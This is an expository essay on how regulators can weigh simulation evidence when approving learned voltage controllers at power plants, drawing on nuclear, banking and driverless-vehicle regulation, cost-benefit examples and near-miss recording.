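The table supports, at most, a conditional conclusion about the region. If all forty plants use the tested version of the policy and the seven remaining assumptions hold, a fault on this line in heat of up to 43°C does not start a cascade within five minutes in the simulation. Direct measurements let the planner make a firmer but narrower claim, that the tested controller supported the voltage through up to ten evenly spaced dips to 60%.

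The table does not support a probability that the region will survive, because several of the assumptions have no data behind them and multiplying guesses would only hide that. Cheerla reached a similar conclusion about a calculation that EirGrid, Ireland's grid operator, uses to limit total data-centre demand. The calculation relies on models that data-centre owners submit and on EirGrid's own simulations. Cheerla treats the result as a prediction, because nobody has compared it with a measurement, and accepts it only as a limit that depends on the submitted models being right.

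The table also shows where more work would help. The assumption about customers' equipment is probably the weakest, since the tests stop ten percentage points short of the voltage needed, but it is also among the cheapest to check. Laboratory tests cannot settle whether forty real plants would interact as forty software copies do, so that will remain an assumption even after much more testing.

### Is controller A safer than controller B?

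The planner may only need to know which of two controllers is safer. A comparison can be credible even when neither controller's estimated risk is, because many errors affect both controllers equally. For example, if the simulator makes line faults ten times too frequent, both controllers will appear to cause ten times too many cascades, but the safer one will still appear to cause fewer. The planner can also test both controllers on the same simulated faults, so that neither gets an easier set.

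*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* distinguishes two contexts of use under V&V 40. The first is whether a design change, such as a different number of screw holes, makes a plate worse than the existing design, and the second is whether the model can predict the performance of a new shape.

A simulator ranks two controllers correctly as long as its errors for them differ by less than the gap it shows between them. The simulator that left out stalled air conditioners did not meet this condition, because its errors for the two policies differed by 25 percentage points and the gap it showed was 5. The planner should therefore be most suspicious of errors that a controller could exploit, such as voltage that recovers too easily.

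Even if a simulator predicts every individual dip correctly, it can rank controllers in the wrong order if its proportion of deep dips is wrong. Suppose controller A starts a cascade in 1% of shallow dips and 40% of deep ones, while controller B does so in 3% of shallow dips and 10% of deep ones. Controller A is safer only if deep dips are rare.

| Share of dips that are deep | Cascades per dip with A | Cascades per dip with B |
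|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 3.7% |

The order reverses when deep dips make up 6.25% of the total. With no deep dips on record, the planner cannot know whether the region's share is above or below that threshold. But the planner can say that B is safer in deep dips and A in shallow ones, which is more useful than naming a single winner.

Rankings also depend on how goals are weighted. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) compared five ventilation policies in a simulated building under identical random conditions, and their order changed with the weight given to air quality, energy and comfort. The building was invented, so the result does not show which policy to install, but a planner choosing between rare large blackouts and frequent small ones would face the same difficulty.

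Before relying on a ranking, the planner should repeat the comparison with different load models, shares of deep dips and measures of harm. If A does better every time, the claim that A is safer than B is much better supported than any estimate of A's risk, though both could still be unsafe.

### Do credibility scores reward paperwork?

Critics can argue, with some justification, that these procedures measure how well a team documents its work rather than how well its model predicts. An older NASA software handbook notes that several requirements in the agency's modelling standard begin with "Shall document" and require nothing beyond the documentation. A team could comply with these requirements by clearly stating that it had done nothing. Barbedienne and colleagues say that five frameworks, including NASA's, rely largely on developers' reports about themselves. ESRD, a simulation software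 company, points out that NASA's recommended charts rank the maturity of a process.

Combining the scores into one number can hide a lack of validation. A model that scored 4 on ten of NASA's factors and 0 on validation would average 3.6 out of 4, even though nobody had compared it with a real system. NASA's charts avoid this by showing each factor separately.

NASA's worksheets are useful because documentation exposes gaps. Without a written statement that nobody tested the loads below 70% voltage, a decision-maker might assume that somebody had. The top validation score also requires real data, so a team cannot honestly earn it through paperwork alone. NASA itself defends the worksheets by citing studies in which deaths and complications fell after surgical teams adopted checklists. That argument is weaker because it is only an analogy, and a checklist that can remind surgeons of a known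 step cannot tell modellers about a dip counter they don't know exists.

The planner can reduce the remaining problem by having someone other than the vendor run the decisive tests, and by limiting the conclusion when a test is missing, however good the other scores are. Researchers could test whether high scores go with accurate predictions by scoring a set of grid models now and comparing the models' predictions with disturbances over the next few years. Cheerla describes his eight questions as a proposed procedure, not a validated standard.

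## How should regulators use results that history cannot check?

The planner's conclusion about the forty plants depends on seven assumptions, but a regulator still has to approve the controllers, refuse them or attach conditions. Refusal has risks too, because the plants would keep their older controls, which may also respond badly to a deep voltage dip, and would lose any savings from the learned controllers.

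### Questions that science cannot answer

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of fact "trans-scientific" when people can ask them of science but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was whether a small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Testing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

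Another example was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers estimated from trees of component failures at around 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check them, or prove that the trees included every way a reactor might fail. Even that experiment would be too small. By the rule of three, showing such a low rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million reactor-years without an accident. Missing failure modes are the more practical worry for the planner, because AEMO's models of South Australia had left out the turbines' dip counters.

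Weinberg thought science could answer some questions about accidents. Experts agreed that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless something else intervened, but they disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Similarly, a good simulation might show what happens to the region if all forty plants absorb reactive power in a deep dip, without showing how likely they are to do so.

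A reply in the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, called the idea useful but objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for the forty plants because a laboratory test can show how one controller responds to a dip to 60% of normal voltage, but not the yearly probability of a regional cascade. Records cannot supply that probability either, because the grid would change long before anyone had collected 3,000 years of them.

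Weinberg wanted researchers to answer every question they could. The remaining disputes of fact would then go to hearings at which opposing experts cross-examine each other, and questions of value would go to the political process. He thought scientists had a duty to state the limits of their knowledge, and complained that neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation would admit that the question was unresolvable. He also suggested changing the technology so that the unanswerable question mattered less. Reactor builders had cut emissions to a hundredth of the original limit or less, which made the argument over whether that limit was safe much less contentious.

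### Who should have to prove what?

A regulator could act on the best available estimate. Every decision implies some estimate of the risk, so a regulator who ignores the stated one is still relying on an unstated one. This approach also treats old and new controllers alike. But a single figure does not show how much evidence supports it. A 31% chance of a cascade looks the same whether it comes from hundreds of recorded faults or from averaging two equally likely estimates, 2% and 60%, as in the earlier example of air conditioners that might stall.

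A stricter regulator might use simulation only to find weaknesses, never to show safety. A simulated failure gives engineers something specific to check, and a false alarm wastes only some of their time. A simulated success may be worthless, as it would have been in South Australia, where the models stayed stable through the faults that blacked out the real grid. But under this rule, the regulator would have no way to approve a controller for states that nobody can stage. The rule would also block most conventional plants, because planners rely on simulation to judge their behavior in severe faults too. The regulator would probably approve controllers anyway, on weaker grounds such as a clean operating record.

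The argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever installs the controller is that the vendor and the plant owners profit from it, while the whole region would suffer a blackout. The vendor also holds the code and the training data. Weinberg cites the law professor Harold Green, who argued that the public's representatives at licensing hearings usually knew less than the applicant's.

A regulator that sets a burden of proof must also decide how much proof is enough. Weinberg points out that no finite experiment can prove something totally harmless, so a demand for certainty would amount to a ban. It would also protect older equipment that never had to meet the same standard. The regulator could instead require proof of specific claims that a vendor can test, for example that the installed policy injects reactive power in each of an agreed set of voltage dips to 60%.

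The remaining option is to permit operation only within the tested range and widen that range as evidence grows. The EU is doing this with driverless vehicles, which it has allowed for certain uses since 2022, with a cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift the cap, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

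A driverless car can stop at the edge of its permitted area, but a power plant cannot avoid a voltage dip. The regulator can ban the learned policy on very hot days or when lines are heavily loaded, but for deep dips the plant needs a fallback that takes over in time. The regulator should also base each extension of the range on tests and recordings of deeper dips, since five years without deep dips would add almost no evidence about a dip to 60%. With those two changes, this position suits the forty plants best, and the vendor can still be responsible for supporting each extension.

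### A worked decision

Suppose the unrestricted controllers save €20 million a year and a cascade costs €5 billion. Compared with the old controls, the new ones add some yearly probability of a cascade. On average, they are worth having if that added probability is below

€20 million / €5 billion = 0.004

or 0.4% a year. Now suppose the simulations and the expert panel support a range from 0.01% to 2%. Expected blackout costs rise by €0.5 million a year at the low end and by €100 million at the high end. The break-even point lies inside the range, so the simulation cannot settle the matter.

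Averaging over the range doesn't help, because the average depends on how the regulator spreads probability across it. If every value is equally likely, the average is about 1%, which costs €50 million a year, and the regulator should refuse. But the regulator might instead consider a value between 0.01% and 0.1% as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude in this way gives an average of

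(2% − 0.01%) / ln(2/0.01) ≈ 0.38%

which costs about €19 million, and the regulator should narrowly approve. No data favour either assumption.

Restricting the controllers changes the choice. The table adds two ways to restrict them, with invented but plausible figures. In one, the plants go back to a hand-written droop rule on the hottest days. In the other, a tested fallback takes over in every deep dip, and the saving is calculated after subtracting the cost of the tests.

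| Option | Yearly saving | Break-even added probability | Credible range | Net yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | €20 million | 0.40% | 0.01% to 2% | +€19.5 million to −€80 million |
| Droop rule on the hottest days | €16 million | 0.32% | 0.01% to 0.5% | +€15.5 million to −€9 million |
| Tested fallback in deep dips | €17 million | 0.34% | 0.005% to 0.1% | +€16.75 million to +€12 million |

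The hot-day limit reduces the possible loss but leaves the break-even point inside the range. With the fallback, the result is positive across the whole range, so the regulator can approve without knowing the true probability. The fallback's range must include the chance that the fallback fails. That range can still be much narrower, because engineers can read a few lines of hand-written code and test them on real hardware at the relevant voltages.

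The same figures help the regulator decide what further evidence to buy. For simplicity, suppose the unrestricted controllers add either 0.01% or 2%, with a 20% chance of the higher value. Their expected blackout cost is

0.8 × €0.5 million + 0.2 × €100 million = €20.4 million

which is slightly more than they save, so a regulator who could only approve or refuse would refuse. A test that revealed the true value would lead to approval 80% of the time, with a net gain of €19.5 million each time. The test would therefore be worth 0.8 × €19.5 million, or €15.6 million a year.

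The same test would be worth much less if the regulator could approve the fallback instead. Suppose the fallback nets €16.75 million if the policy is good and €12 million if it is bad, for an average of €15.8 million. With the test, the regulator would approve the unrestricted version of a good policy and the fallback version of a bad one, for an average of €18 million. The test would then add only €2.2 million a year.

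Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. A study that lowered the top of the unrestricted range from 2% to 1% would not change it, because the break-even point would still lie within the range. Measuring the fallback's delay on real hardware costs little and would change the decision immediately if the fallback proved too slow.

The €5 billion cost assigned to a cascade is partly a value judgement. At €10 billion, the break-even probability would halve to 0.2%. The calculation also treats a small chance of a very large loss as equal to a steady small loss, and ignores that the people who lose power may not share in the savings. Weinberg would leave these choices to the political process.

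### Lessons from reactors, banks and driverless cars

Nuclear regulators try to avoid relying on any single estimate. Under the principle of defence in depth, a reactor has several layers of protection, such as automatic shutdown, emergency cooling, a containment building and evacuation plans. If one layer fails, the others may still prevent a disaster.

Weinberg describes a disagreement over one of these layers, the containment shell. Soviet engineers had left shells off their pressurised-water reactors because they considered an accident severe enough to need one incredible, and they doubted that a shell would hold in one anyway. American reactors had shells, and by 1972 newer Soviet pressurised-water reactors did too. Weinberg thought public debate had contributed to the American emphasis on safety. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was a different Soviet design, without a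 full containment building.

Extra layers of protection help only if they fail for different reasons and act in time. In 2016, South Australia had an emergency scheme for disconnecting customers, but the grid's frequency fell too fast for it to work. A fallback at the forty plants would be a poor second layer if it used the same faulty voltage measurement as the learned policy.

In its annual bank stress test, the US Federal Reserve describes a severe recession, uses its own models to estimate what large banks would lose in it, and uses the results to set part of their required capital. This doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a crisis. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so it offers some protection even in a crisis unlike the scenario. A grid regulator could similarly require enough reactive power reserves for the grid to survive a wrong response at all forty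 plants.

Banks also face rules about the models they run themselves. In 2011 guidance, US regulators asked banks for "effective challenge" of their models, meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and influence to get a model changed. The Bank of England's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital.

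The rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum approved in June 2026 are the closest precedent for learned controllers. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor vehicles in service and equip them to record safety data.

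Minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe rules that depend more on in-service monitoring and the manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. A June 2026 amendment proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. An earlier United Nations regulation on driver assistance has an annex on the credibility of virtual testing.

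The EU's existing rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, set more definite limits on simulation. Manufacturers may use it in approval testing, but it cannot be the only basis for approval, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. A credibility assessment sets the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulation. For the planner's simulation, that envelope might end at 70% of normal voltage, where the laboratory tests of air conditioners stop.

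The EU requires manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios for the simulation to perform the same way outside them. This is too optimistic, because no set of shallow dips could ensure it for the policy 2d − 20d³, which reverses its response only in deep dips.

| Regime | How the regulator uses models | Protection if a model is wrong | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear defence in depth | To analyse accidents and check safety margins | Separate layers of equipment and emergency plans | Long established; a May 2025 presidential order gave the US regulator 18 months to revise its rules |
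| US bank stress tests | To estimate losses in a chosen scenario | Capital that absorbs losses from any cause | Long established; the Federal Reserve proposed in October 2025 to publish its models |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | As part of the evidence, alongside physical tests | Limits on use and, for most uses, on numbers | In force, with valet-parking rules added in March 2026 |
| UN rules for driverless vehicles | As part of a safety case | Monitoring and reporting after approval | Approved by the forum in June 2026, not yet in force as a type-approval regulation |

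The formal notice, United Nations (2026), gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the type-approval regulation, No. 185. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the UN rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

A separate global technical regulation covers countries such as the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, and must give a reason if it cannot. The UN vote therefore created no US requirement by itself.

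Manufacturers can now use a common standard, ISO/PAS 34506, to qualify their simulations. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 that it covers a simulation's performance, how a team developed it and how people use it. The standard's principles can also apply to ships and aircraft, and grid regulators could adopt them.

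### What energy regulators now ask of AI

Energy regulators have so far asked more about where companies use AI than about how it behaves in extreme states. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into AI at electric, gas and water utilities. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the regulators see new risks for critical infrastructure. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) reports that utilities will have to report twice a year.

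The order gave utilities 60 days, until 16 November, to list every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the Commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the Commission's list of concerns, which includes "functional brittleness", probably the listed concern closest to failure in off-distribution states. The Commission defines an AI system broadly enough to include a learned voltage controller and any tool that predicts outages.

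An inventory is a sensible start, because a regulator cannot request tests of controllers it doesn't know about. But a utility could list a voltage controller and describe its approval process without reporting what the controller does at 60% voltage. The order might also not cover the forty plants if independent companies own them. The US and Australian model-submission rules require more technical detail but treat a learned policy as ordinary software, and the EU AI Act's documentation duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

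### When emergency planners trusted a simulation

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a 16-month project with five members of a university's emergency team. The researchers built simulated crowds in which a language model chose what each person did and said. In the first version, 100 simulated students spread misinformation online after a lockdown announcement. The team members cared about misinformation but doubted the simulation because they had no way to check it. They could not easily get social media data from past emergencies, and some of the important conversations would be private.

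The group switched to the graduation ceremony, which the planners see every year. When the researchers watched the 2025 ceremony, they found that their simulation had included students but no families. More than half of the people present were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating as students went to find them.

The researchers added families and increased the crowd to about 13,000. The planners then agreed that the simulation matched an ordinary exit, including the roughly 20 minutes it took, and became willing to use it for severe weather and bomb threats. In simulated severe weather, 80% of the crowd left in 23% less time when one more exit was open, while moving the volunteers barely helped. The team changed its volunteer guidance and its procedures for different emergencies, and sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review.

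The planners found simulations useful only where they could first check familiar behaviour against experience, a requirement Li and colleagues call a "validation filter". The missing families show why this check is worth making. But the planners had much less support for extending their trust from an ordinary exit to an emergency. Frightened people may behave differently from people leaving a ceremony, just as a policy that works at 90% of normal voltage may fail at 60%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency and did not test whether the new procedures made anyone safer. They also studied only one team.

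If regulators accepted only scenarios that could be checked in full against experience, they would exclude the cases that matter most. The heatwave fault would fail this test, as the misinformation model did despite its importance, and regulators would learn most about events that are easy to observe. Comparison with experience works better as an entry requirement. A simulation that cannot reproduce ordinary faults would be rejected, and one that can would still need separate evidence for each part that operates outside its tested range.

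The regulator could also demand less evidence for low-risk precautions than for removing protection. The university's new volunteer guidance would do little harm if the simulation were wrong. Similarly, an unchecked simulation could justify adding the heatwave fault to a control-room drill or lowering a power limit on very hot days, but not switching off the fallback.

### Favourable models and overstretched regulators

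An applicant who can choose the model has an incentive to choose a favourable one. Suppose a dangerous controller has a 20% chance of passing under each of five defensible load models, and the results are independent. A vendor who tries all five and submits the best result will pass with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

without using a model that anyone would call unreasonable. The regulator can prevent this by naming the load models in advance or by requiring the vendor to report every run.

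Testing every controller independently would take far more laboratory time than most regulators probably have. If five vendors each retrained their policies four times a year, and every version needed the 14-day laboratory programme described earlier, the tests would occupy one set of equipment for 280 days a year, not counting the time needed to write reports and investigate failures.

Even a regulator with plenty of experts can seem too close to the applicants. Weinberg describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission's staff examined every reactor application closely before the public hearing. Green complained that the staff then sided with the applicant at the hearing. Weinberg replied that many applicants disagreed and resented the slow, painstaking reviews.

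An independent simulation would stop the vendor from controlling the choice of model. The regulator could charge applicants a fee and use it to hire an independent team. But a second simulator with the same flawed load model would add little, so the team should concentrate on the parts where the two simulators are most likely to share errors, for instance by measuring how air conditioners behave at low voltage.

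### Predictions registered before commissioning

A registered prediction is a forecast that someone deposits with a third party before anyone knows the outcome. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance, partly to stop them from hiding an unwelcome result or changing the main question afterwards.

For the forty plants, the vendor and the planner could deposit a frozen copy of each plant model, its digital fingerprint and the error they consider acceptable before the plant enters service. After each voltage dip, an independent engineer would feed the recorded voltage into the frozen model and compare its output with the plant's. Nobody could keep adjusting the model until it fitted, as engineers did with the western outage of 1996. Cheerla found no successful test of this kind for any particular data centre, but a registration rule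 would produce such tests regularly.

The regulator could also check whether a model is overconfident. If its 90% ranges contain only 60 of 100 recorded responses, the ranges are too narrow. But all forty plants may respond to the same dip, so the 100 responses could come from as few as three dips and be far from independent.

Most of these dips would be shallow, so a good score on them would support the model only for shallow dips. But if the same controllers encountered a deep dip anywhere, the frozen model would provide a prediction of their response that had not been fitted to the event. Each retraining of the controllers would require a new deposit.

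### Mandatory recording of near misses

Near misses can provide evidence closer to the edge of the tested range. In a dip to 80% of normal voltage, the droop rule 2d injects reactive power equal to 40% of the plant's rating, while the policy 2d − 20d³ injects only 24%. The policy starts absorbing reactive power only when voltage falls below about 68%. Regulators could therefore find the problem in a recording of the dip to 80%, before it caused any harm.

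The regulator has to define a near miss in advance, or owners will each decide for themselves. For the forty plants, a recording could start automatically when:

- the voltage falls below 90% of normal
- the fallback takes over from the policy
- the plant absorbs reactive power while its voltage is low
- a dip counter reaches its limit without exceeding it
- the plant comes within a set margin of disconnecting

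Recording only output would miss some of these, such as a dip counter at its limit. The record therefore also needs internal counters, the fallback's status and the policy version. Recorders need clocks accurate enough to put events at different plants in order, which some lacked in the Iberian blackout.

The draft guidance for the UN vehicle rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. Grid regulators could do something similar, but if owners risk a fine for every near miss, they will press for a narrow definition of "near miss". Regulators could instead fine owners for missing recordings and use the near misses to decide what to test next.

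These recordings would give no warning of some dangerous responses. If a policy's behavior changed abruptly at 65% of normal voltage, recordings of dips to 80% would show no problem, so the vendor would still have to test deep dips in the laboratory before the plants entered service.
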